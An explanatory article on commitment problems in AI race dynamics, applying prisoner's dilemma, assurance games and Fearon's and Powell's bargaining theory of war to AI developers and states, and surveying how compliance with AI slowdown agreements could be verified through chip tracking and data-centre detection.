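# Commitment problems in AI safety disputes between developers or states

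## What a commitment problem is

A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit all sides but fails because at least one of them will have reason to break it later and cannot credibly promise not to. Economists and scholars of war developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and it now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). The companies and governments behind the most capable AI systems might all prefer to slow down so that safety work can keep up, but race anyway because none can be sure that the others would honour an agreement.

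Take two developers of equal strength, each of which can slow down or race. If both slow, each has time to test what it builds, and the outcome is worth 3 to each, in whatever mix of profit, safety and influence it cares about. If both race, they cut corners and neither gets ahead, which is worth 1 to each. A developer that slows while its rival races loses its customers and its say over the technology, and gets 0. That leaves one number open, the value of racing while the other side holds back. One developer's payoffs look like this, and its rival's mirror them:

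| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The developer slows | 3 | 0 |
| The developer races | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Suppose that if its rival slows, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing, and that if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is the better choice either way. The same is true for the rival, so both race and end with 1, when they could have had 3 by both slowing. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would have done better by keeping quiet. In discussions of the game, to defect is to break an agreement, openly or secretly, for one's own gain.

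If the open number drops to 2, perhaps because a developer in a hurry is more likely to lose control of what it builds, slowing becomes the best reply to a rival that slows (3 against 2), while racing is still the best reply to a rival that races (1 against 0). This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Both slowing and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one the developers reach depends on whether they trust each other to slow.

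If the rival slows with probability p, slowing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Slowing is therefore better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing is also worth 3p, but racing is worth 1 + 3p, so racing is better however much a side trusts its rival to slow.

### Which game the rivals are in

The usual argument for racing to build AI is that "they" will build it if "we" do not. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, describes this as the stock answer to students who ask why anyone is still building something so dangerous. The argument treats the race as a game in which restraint is never the better choice.

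In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute this for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every mental task. They accept the racers' premise that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. But they argue that, if so, a rival has grounds to attack before the project is finished, a loss of control would threaten the state that built the system, and whoever commands the system at home could escape every constitutional check. They conclude that states face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and restraint alone 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above one in nine. That threshold is far below one half because mutual restraint is assigned a value of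 10, which is illustrative and not an estimate.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, shows what determines whether such a race is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two countries each choose a steady or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. The country that gets there first receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first; if only one accelerates, the steady country's chance drops to x. Any acceleration, by either side, lowers both countries' payoffs by c because of the shared danger. Before c is subtracted, a country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the countries are in a prisoner's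 dilemma when that gain exceeds c.

If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain from accelerating alone is 2 before subtracting the shared danger. When that danger is 1, a country gets 7 by accelerating alone and 6 if both stay steady, so both accelerate. When the danger is 3, accelerating alone yields only 5, and mutual steadiness becomes stable. In both cases, a country whose rival is already accelerating does best to accelerate too, since the danger falls on both countries anyway.

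*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar dividing line by a different method. Its model assumes that a state that races and wins faces a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, the model gives a prisoner's dilemma, or something close to it, as long as losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in an assurance game. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. When one state has a clear lead, the leader can also pause while the laggard races to catch up. The exact thresholds depend on the model's assumptions and deserve little weight. The more general finding is that the game depends on how bad each government believes losing control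 would be, and those beliefs can differ and change.

Talking may not be enough for rivals in an assurance game, because neither can observe the other's payoffs. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach the better outcome if coordination were their only problem, but here each rival must also judge whether the other is telling the truth. A developer for which racing alone is worth 4 has every reason to say it is worth 2. A developer for which it really is worth 2 will rationally race if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be lying about this.

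### Three reasons deals fail

Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement should leave both sides better off. This puzzle is the starting point of what scholars call the bargaining model of war. Fearon's two main answers were private information, which each side has an incentive to misrepresent, and commitment problems. For AI, it helps to divide the information problem further, into disagreement about the facts and conduct that others cannot see.

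Disagreement can prevent a deal even when every party would keep it. Fearon recounts that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Russia therefore saw no need to compromise. Japan could not correct the error because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims of strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have ruined the plan. Two AI developers could fail to reach a deal for the same reason if each privately expects to win the race, or if one takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously and the other regards it as science fiction.

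Parties that agree on every fact about the technology may still be unable to tell who is complying. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that states may sign a safety agreement and continue development through classified programmes or private companies. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) observed that bargainers often have to base their terms on something observable, even when it isn't what they care about. For example, an employer pays a salesman commission on sales because nobody can measure skill and effort. An agreement to "be careful" with AI may likewise need terms based on something observable.

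The commitment problem proper is the inability to bind oneself to a deal. Fearon isolated it with examples in which the states have no secrets, their motives never change, and each understands the other perfectly. The deal still fails, because everyone can see that one side will gain by breaking it. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him, and may mean it. But once the prisoner is free, nothing holds him to the oath, and the two may search for a way to make it binding without finding one.

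So even perfect honesty today does not help much. A developer could open its books, say truthfully that it would prefer both companies to slow down, and be believed by everyone. But if the payoff from racing alone will still be 4 next year, its listeners can work out that it will then have a reason to race. Outside Fearon's simplified case, motives also change, which makes the problem worse, because the people who make a promise are often not the people who must keep it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives two examples. A company's managers may sincerely intend to put safety first and then face pressure from shareholders to cut corners. In the United States, a 2023 presidential order required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government, but the requirement ended when the administration changed.

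The developer and the prisoner both lack a credible commitment. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, defines this as a pledge that adversaries believe the maker will uphold. They usually believe it because keeping it will be in the maker's interest when the time comes. Threats need to be credible as much as promises do, but according to the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, a threat burdens its maker when it fails, while a promise does so when it succeeds. A party that promises to slow down therefore bears the burden after the other side has already done its part.

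### Who can bind whom

People solve commitment problems every day by making promises that a court can enforce. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges, and Schelling explains that this right is the power to make a promise. Nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if it could break the agreement without consequence. Legal enforcement has limits even within one country. A company with no assets cannot pay damages, and the law will not enforce some agreements between competitors.

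States have no such court. Scholars of international relations call this anarchy, which Fearon defines as the absence of an authority capable of policing agreements. He compares states under anarchy to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather they leave each other alone than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk to himself, so neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The prospect of meeting again, which keeps many business partners honest, doesn't help here because a man shot in the back can't retaliate later. How closely AI resembles this case depends on how long a lead would last. If the first to reach superintelligence could dominate everyone else, the comparison is close. Some analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly, in which case future dealings would matter more.

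Some parties to AI disputes share a court that could enforce an agreement between them, and others do not. The leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, answer to the same courts, so a contract between them could in principle have force. China's developers include Alibaba and DeepSeek. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, as Roussel and colleagues note. No court can compel both an American and a Chinese developer if their governments object. Each government can bind the companies on its own soil, but no higher authority can bind the governments themselves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names the United States and China as the countries at the forefront. It quotes President Donald Trump's claim that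 whoever wins at AI wins, but says that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

### Verification and enforcement

People often confuse two common remedies for commitment problems, verification and enforcement. Verification is how one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement. Enforcement is whatever penalizes breaking the agreement or makes breaking it impossible.

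Katzke and Futerman distinguish assurance games from prisoner's dilemmas by their payoffs, which verification does not change. In an assurance game the payoffs don't need to change, because neither side wants to cheat a partner that cooperates, and each lacks only confidence that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side already expects the other to race, so inspections would only confirm what it expects.

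Enforcement can make slowing the better choice. In the earlier game, where racing alone is worth 4, suppose an authority fines any developer that races. With a fine of 2, racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, and racing together is worth −1 instead of 1. Slowing is now better whatever the rival does (3 against 2, and 0 against −1), and any fine above 1 has the same effect. If the authority catches racers only some of the time, the fine multiplied by the chance of catching them must exceed 1. A fine of 2 therefore works only if the authority catches more than half of violations, while a fine of 10 works if it catches just over one in ten. Larger fines can make up for less reliable inspection, but no fine works without any inspection. Abraham and colleagues likewise say that punishment between states is effective only if a country can detect that its rival has stopped cooperating.

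It is hard to find anyone who could fine a state for breaking an agreement. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could shift the payoffs when survival is at stake. They rely on verification instead, which is reasonable if they are right about which game the states are playing, but much less so if they are wrong. Retaliation can partly solve the problem. A rival that spots a breach early can start racing too, which leaves the cheater with a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 it could have kept by complying. If the rival spots the breach too late, the cheater keeps its 4.

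## Why a deal that benefits both sides can still collapse

The payoffs in those games never change. Real rivals grow stronger or weaker, so a bargain that suits both of them this year may not suit one of them next year. Fearon and another political scientist, Robert Powell, showed that rivals who see such a change coming may fight straight away, even when they agree about every fact and a bargain would leave both better off. Both wrote about war, but the argument covers any wasteful move that lets one side lock in a share of what is at stake while it still can. Between AI developers, that move might be an all-out race. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell finds the same mechanism in other scholars' accounts of coups, civil wars and politicians who insulate a policy from their successors.

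### What fighting wastes

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1. The weaker side would win a fight three times in ten, and fighting would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side. On average, a fight is worth 0.2 to the weaker side (0.3 − 0.1) and 0.6 to the stronger (0.7 − 0.1). The total is only 0.8 because the fight destroys 0.2. Any split that gives the stronger side between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting would. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range.

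There is a range of deals that both sides prefer to war, however uneven the odds, because a side that will probably lose will settle for little. Fearon therefore thinks that neither the lack of a world government nor a state's expectation of gaining more than it loses is enough to explain a war, since a bargain could still have spared both sides the damage of fighting.

Powell argues that a prize that can't be divided, as supremacy in AI might be, creates a commitment problem. The two sides could draw lots for it, with odds that match their chances of winning a fight, and avoid the losses from fighting. But whoever lost the draw might then prefer to fight, so a promise to accept the result may not be credible.

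### When one side is getting stronger

Now suppose the dispute lasts two periods, with a prize of 1 in each. Each side still loses 0.1 if there is conflict, and a side that wins in the first period takes both prizes. One side's chance of winning rises from 0.3 in the first period to 0.7 in the second, and both sides know this.

If they fight at once, the declining side gets 1.3 on average (2 × 0.7 − 0.1) and the rising side gets 0.5 (2 × 0.3 − 0.1). A split of 0.7 to 0.3 in both periods would give them 1.4 and 0.6, so each would be better off by 0.1. But in the second period the rising side could get 0.6 by fighting, so it will no longer settle for 0.3. The declining side's chance of winning has dropped to 0.3, so it would accept as little as 0.2, and the rising side can successfully demand the other 0.8.

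The declining side expects this and wants its compensation in advance. The rising side can offer at most the whole first prize, which would give the declining side 1 now and 0.2 later. The declining side fights because that total of 1.2 is less than the 1.3 it gets by fighting.

| | Declining side | Rising side |
|---|---|---|
| They fight in the first period | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| They split 0.7 to 0.3 in both periods | 1.4 | 0.6 |
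| The rising side gives up the first prize, then takes 0.8 of the second | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Both sides do better in the second row than in the first, but they cannot reach that deal because nothing will make the rising side keep to it in the second period.

This result depends on who sets the terms in the second period. The example follows Fearon in assuming that the rising side does. Powell asks whether any division would keep the peace. The rising side needs only 0.6 to refrain from fighting, so a declining side that bargained well might keep 0.4, for a total of 1.4, and would then have no reason to attack. The deal collapses once the rising side's later chance of winning exceeds 0.6 on Fearon's assumption, or 0.8 on Powell's. A jump from 0.3 to 0.9 would bring conflict on either.

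Raising the cost of conflict helps less than one might expect, because it also lowers the value of waiting. If the cost to each side doubles to 0.2, fighting at once is worth only 1.2 to the declining side, but waiting is worth only 1.1 because the share that side would accept later drops to 0.1. If the rising side dictates terms, the declining side prefers to wait only when the cost to each side exceeds 0.4.

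Assuming only two periods also makes peace look easier than it often is. The first period's prize is half of everything at stake, so the rising side can concede a great deal in advance. When the stakes stretch over many periods, one period's prize is only a small share of the total. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus that the sides save by not fighting. If conflict would destroy a tenth of the value at stake, and both sides care about the future nearly as much as the present, a rise of just over 11 percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough to cause a breakdown.

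Fearon argues that a declining side may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even though it does not expect to be attacked. Such an attack is called preventive. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have given it leverage over a country that relied on that oil.

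The motive also played a part in 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was vulnerable, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. This problem made Germany more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the war by itself.

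Sometimes the concession itself gives the side that receives it more bargaining power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it could not be sure that Stalin wouldn't use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Handing over advanced chips or the trained weights of a leading model could raise the same worry in an AI deal, since the recipient would be in a stronger position in the next round of bargaining.

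A rising side may benefit from limiting its own strength. Suppose it could credibly cap its chance of winning in the second period at 0.5. The declining side could then count on 0.4 in that period, so it would accept 0.9 of the first prize. The rising side would get 0.7 in total, compared with 0.5 from fighting. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. Great powers that gained territory were expected to let the others gain too, which reduced the others' incentive to attack.

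The speed of the change matters as much as its size. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell examines, each piece of territory that a state receives makes it stronger. If strength grows smoothly with territory, the two states never fight, because the weaker one gives ground a little at a time and is never better off resisting. War can return if strength jumps at some point, for example when a mountain pass changes hands. Powell finds that if war destroys a real share of the prize, only a large jump guarantees war.

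Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may prefer one expensive war to paying forever. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. In Powell's model, if two patient rivals together spend 20% of their resources on deterrence and war would permanently destroy only 15%, at least one would rather fight. An AI slowdown would face a similar problem if each side kept huge reserves of computing power ready in case the other abandoned the agreement.

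### First-strike advantage

A pre-emptive attack is instead motivated by fear that the other side will strike first. This fear can tempt either side to attack even if the two are equally strong and their underlying strength never changes.

In a simple example, two equal sides dispute a prize worth 1, and fighting does 0.1 of damage to each. If they attack at the same moment, each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.4 to each, less than the 0.5 each would get from an equal split. But if a side that strikes first wins 65% of the time, a surprise attack is worth 0.55 (0.65 − 0.1). Each side would then need at least 0.55 of the prize to be sure of leaving the other alone, and no split is safe because those shares add up to more than 1. If striking first raised the odds only to 55%, an attack would be worth 0.45 and an equal split would hold. In general, no split is safe when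 the gap between a side's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it strikes second exceeds the combined damage to the two sides.

This applies only where striking first improves the odds of winning. Fearon notes that if striking first only reduces the attacker's losses, the range of workable bargains narrows but does not disappear. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, a state whose main concern is survival may become more cautious.

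Fearon also doubts that first-strike advantage has often caused a war on its own. The powers of 1914 believed strongly that attacking first gave an advantage, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks the advantage more plausibly narrows the range of workable bargains, which makes other quarrels or misjudgements more likely to end in war.

Powell showed that pre-emption is another case of shifting power. A side that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, so its position worsens as soon as it decides to wait. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) restate the result as a choice between striking and letting the advantage pass to the other side.

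### Does AI bring this kind of shift?

Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems that then speed up the next round, is the most obvious way power could shift fast enough to break a deal. Suppose two developers have agreed to go slowly, and one is about to automate most of its research. Its competitor can foresee that within months the first developer may be too far ahead to care about complaints. The competitor may therefore prefer to break the agreement now, while it still has a chance in a race. In the example's terms, the developer about to pull ahead is rising and its competitor is declining, even if the two look equal today.

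*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's analysis to states. It concludes that commitment problems, more than private information, create a significant risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence. The essay calls this war pre-emptive, but in Fearon's terms, attacking a rival because it will soon be stronger is preventive war.

How well the theory fits depends on how much power a lead would bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for complete world domination. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing usually avoid the phrase. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has written of "robust military superiority", which is a weaker claim. In the worked example, military superiority might correspond to a 0.5 chance of winning later, which leaves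 room for a deal, while world domination might correspond to 0.9, which is too high for one.

Nobody knows which of these is right, but a state can act on the worst case without being certain of it. Suppose the declining side thinks that its rival's breakthrough will either raise the rival's chance of winning to 0.9 or leave it at 0.3. Under dictated terms, the declining side would keep none of the second prize if the rival's chance is 0.9, and 0.6 of it if the chance is 0.3. If the two outcomes are equally likely, it can expect to keep 0.3 of the second prize. Adding the whole first prize gives 1.3, which is exactly the value of fighting at once, so it fights if it thinks a decisive breakthrough is more likely than not.

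In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give several reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive. Capability may grow in small steps, so that a system dominates rivals fifteen steps behind it but not a rival one step behind. Catching up is often easier than pushing ahead, because followers can train on a leader's outputs. Followers can also steal its models, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that any leading company could soon keep out a determined state. They concede that an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds the next, could still open a large gap. But they add that it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no human group would hold the advantage.

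In a later essay in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that nuclear powers will still be able to destroy one another after AGI arrives. A first strike that destroyed every enemy nuclear weapon would be enormously complex, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements, systems cut off from any network, and other ways of delivering a bomb. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI would put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups.

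That is a strong argument against the most extreme shift in power, but it does not remove the preventive motive. In Fearon's own 1995 work, a declining state acts because it fears worse terms later. A country that nobody can invade can still face worse terms on trade, territory or its neighbours' loyalties. Directly attacking a rival's AI projects is far more dangerous when the rival has nuclear weapons, so the declining state is more likely to race faster, or to attempt sabotage below the threshold of war, than to invade.

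In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. A government that fears a disarming first strike could act to prevent one even if such a strike is impossible. The contributors disagree about what would calm such fears. Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of ambiguity before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster and more transparent race might shorten it. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners. Brundage's case seems stronger on the theory given here, because a faster race shifts power faster, and rapid shifts destroy bargains. Kreps's proposal would require competitors to be transparent before power shifts, and they have good reasons not to be.

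### Models of an AI race

Most formal models of an AI race leave out the shift over time and ask how much caution rivals will give up to win. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, pioneered this approach in 2016. According to Abraham and colleagues, it studied how the teams' research ability, their hostility to one another and their uncertainty affect the precautions they take, and hence the risk of disaster. In this model, the temptation to drop precautions is strongest when the teams are nearly level. More surprisingly, knowing more about a rival's progress can increase the danger. This may be because a team that knows it is just behind also knows how little caution it has to give up to get ahead. Inspectors who check compliance may therefore do some harm if they also reveal who is ahead. Abraham and colleagues object that the model does not explain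 why anyone invests in the race at all.

*To regulate or not* (2019) presents a model in which participants who follow safety procedures give up some of their payoff, and those who ignore them move faster. The model assumes that the risk falls only on the participants who take it. That might suit a company that releases a faulty product, but it fits badly with loss of control over a very powerful system, which would harm careful and careless developers alike.

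Roussel and colleagues, from KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions, model a harm that falls on everyone. Two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. Four quantities determine the outcome: the capability gap between the leader and the laggard, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and technological uncertainty. A safe victory is worth 1, and the harm from losing control can exceed 1. Depending on the values of these quantities, the states are in one of four "worlds".

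| World | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to; otherwise both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Preemption | Both states race |

(Preemption here means a sprint to be first, not a military strike.)

In the model, which world two states are in can depend on how bad losing control is compared with how good victory is. One example has two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty. If both pause or both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%, but it accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. If losing control is twice as bad as victory is good, a mutual pause is worth 0.50 to each state, racing alone 0.45, racing together 0.13 and pausing alone −0.06. Each state should then pause if the other pauses and race if the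 other races, which is the Trust world. If losing control is only as bad as victory is good, racing alone is worth 0.57, which is more than a mutual pause, so the states are in Preemption.

Subversion, in which one side races while the other pauses, happens only when the two sides are unequal. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both pause or both race. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, the laggard's chance rises from 10% to 33%. The leader still has a 67% chance of winning and avoids causing a catastrophe itself, so it pauses once losing control of the AI is about as bad as winning is good. The laggard keeps racing until losing control is about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. Between those thresholds, the leader pauses but gets no deal, and the laggard creates the risk because it has less to lose by racing.

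Two changes make a mutual pause easier to sustain between equals. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe victory, a pause becomes stable once the cost of losing control reaches about 0.8, rather than about 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty has nearly the same effect. In the model, greater uncertainty makes a burst of speed count for less. Roussel and colleagues interpret it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins.

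They also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, citing expert statements, opinion polls, international summits and new state institutes for AI safety. This evidence is weaker than the mathematics because it shows growing concern, not that any government values avoiding catastrophe more than winning. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it can be developed safely, so its researchers are not neutral on this question.

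In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once, a limitation they acknowledge and the most important one here. A state that pauses never has to decide again after its rival has gained ground, so the model can show that a pause is attractive but not that it will last. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. This can mislead because, as Powell shows, a faction that expects victory to keep it in power may choose a conflict that leaves its own country worse off.

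### Is racing rational?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of the case for racing but still conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and revise the payoffs in three steps. The payoffs represent only the order in which a state should rank the outcomes.

| | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
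| After counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that a lead is decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision is based on the many ways a race could end badly. Even if researchers learned to make AI systems do what their makers intend, someone could use such systems to seize power, a rival could start a preventive war, or people could gradually hand control to machines under competitive pressure. Technical progress alone would not prevent these outcomes, and laws and institutions adapt slowly. Racing also undermines safety research. A test showing that a system is dangerous is of little use if competition keeps its developer from stopping, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems.

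The second revision follows from their doubts about a decisive lead, and it makes racing alone only as good as mutual restraint. The third revision turns the game into an assurance game. With the final payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

This last step is the most doubtful. It raises the payoff for restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would bring further benefits, such as shared safety research and less risk of war. Those benefits come only if cooperation lasts, and whether it can last is the question at issue. The first revision, however, may not go far enough. It lowers the payoff only when both states race, although a state that races alone may also lose control. In the earlier game between two developers, that risk was enough to end the dilemma without any bonus for cooperation.

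The main reply is that fear of coming second can outweigh a danger both sides admit. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Each then has an incentive to launch an unfinished system before its rival can. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a big enough prize for being first outweighs the shared danger. Neither claim contradicts the logic of *Against racing to AGI*, since the dispute is over how large the danger is and how much a winner would gain.

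Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider that situation unrealistic because a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race, and because they saw no real race to AGI under way in mid-2025 and noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems. That observation is the part of their case most likely to become outdated. AI Impacts, a research group, makes a related point that does not depend on it. People can play chess as if to win a tournament when there is no tournament. Similarly, many people building AI quickly does not prove that speed serves their interests, because they may have misjudged their situation.

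But even a state or company that has judged the current payoffs correctly has to consider how they might change. Suppose, as in the final row of the table, that racing alone is worth 3 and mutual restraint is worth 5. If AI systems later become able to speed up their own development, racing alone might be worth 6. Restraint would then no longer be the better choice in that game, however much each side trusted the other. A rival that expects this has a reason to race before it happens, so the deal can collapse while both sides still prefer it.

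## What rivals can check about each other's AI work

A party that cheats on an agreement keeps its gains only if the others find out too late to undo them. Breakout time is how long a violator needs, from the first breach, to gain an advantage that the others can no longer undo. To deter cheating reliably, the others must be able to detect a breach and respond to it in less than that time.

### How much time there is

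Suppose two rivals have agreed to slow down, and one that secretly returned to full speed would need 12 months to get decisively ahead. The other would take 5 months to discover this and 3 more to restart its own projects, for a total of 8 months, which leaves 4 to spare. If AI systems then take over enough of the research to double its speed, the first rival would need only 6 months. Inspectors would work no faster, so the response would come 2 months too late. Even if faster research also halved the time needed to restart projects, the total of 6.5 months would be too long.

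In practice, nobody knows in advance how long detection will take. Suppose inspectors have a one-in-five chance each month of finding a violation, so detection takes 5 months on average, and the response still takes 3 months. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two developers, complying was worth 3, while cheating was worth 4 if the rival noticed too late and 1 if it noticed in time.

| Breakout time | Months in which to find the breach | Chance of finding it in time | Average value of cheating |
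|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 | 87% | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 3 | 49% | 2.5 |
| 4 months | 1 | 20% | 3.4 |

Cheating beats complying only in the last row. With these payoffs, inspection deters cheating even if inspectors succeed in time in only slightly more than a third of cases. But a rival that would lose everything if the inspectors failed may want much better odds.

### Following the chips

AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power. Computing power is the easiest of these to control because it comes from specialised chips, which are physical objects. For this reason, Harack, Trager and colleagues build their plans around chips in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, says inspectors must check both that a party is using its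 declared chips as it says and that it is not using any others. A UN scientific advisory brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), warns that developers' own reports are no substitute for outside checks.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced chips, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and three firms supply the specialised memory. Inspectors at a small number of sites could register each chip and track it to a known data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work with today's technology, partly because the parties could halt production if tracking failed.

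Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred data centres with 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two ways to confirm a chip's location. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. These inspections could start at once. Alternatively, a chip could answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show its maximum distance from each server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds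 must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Neither side would have to admit foreign inspectors, but the chips would need better protection against tampering.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that could be in place in about a year on where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. It suggests that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. But export checks alone would give China no information about the chips that American companies keep at home, and knowing a chip's location is not enough to establish what it is computing.

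### Finding data centres

Satellites can search for large data centres without the other side's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which researchers use as a unit of computing power. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single public analysis, in which an image classifier found every site above it and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

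Smaller sites are harder to identify, including from electricity records, because they look more like ordinary commercial buildings and there are many more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They could not rule out a state deliberately hiding a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger site would be difficult to conceal.

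Some proposed agreements would require finding far smaller clusters than that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China. Its monitoring would begin at 16 H100s, about one six-hundredth of what satellites reliably find.

Better algorithms make dangerous training harder to detect because they reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Suppose a dangerous system takes 80,000 H100s to train today and the requirement halves every year. After three years it would take 10,000, and after four it would take 5,000, which would fit in a data centre too small for satellites to find reliably. Developers may also learn to train one model across many small sites. Partly for these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips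 than into searching for secret data centres.

### What the chips are doing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) points out that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of tool. Security features inside a chip could log its work. Network taps could copy the data passing between chips for inspectors to compare with what the owner declared. Sensors could measure power use, while inspectors re-run a sample of the declared work on separate machines to see whether the results match.

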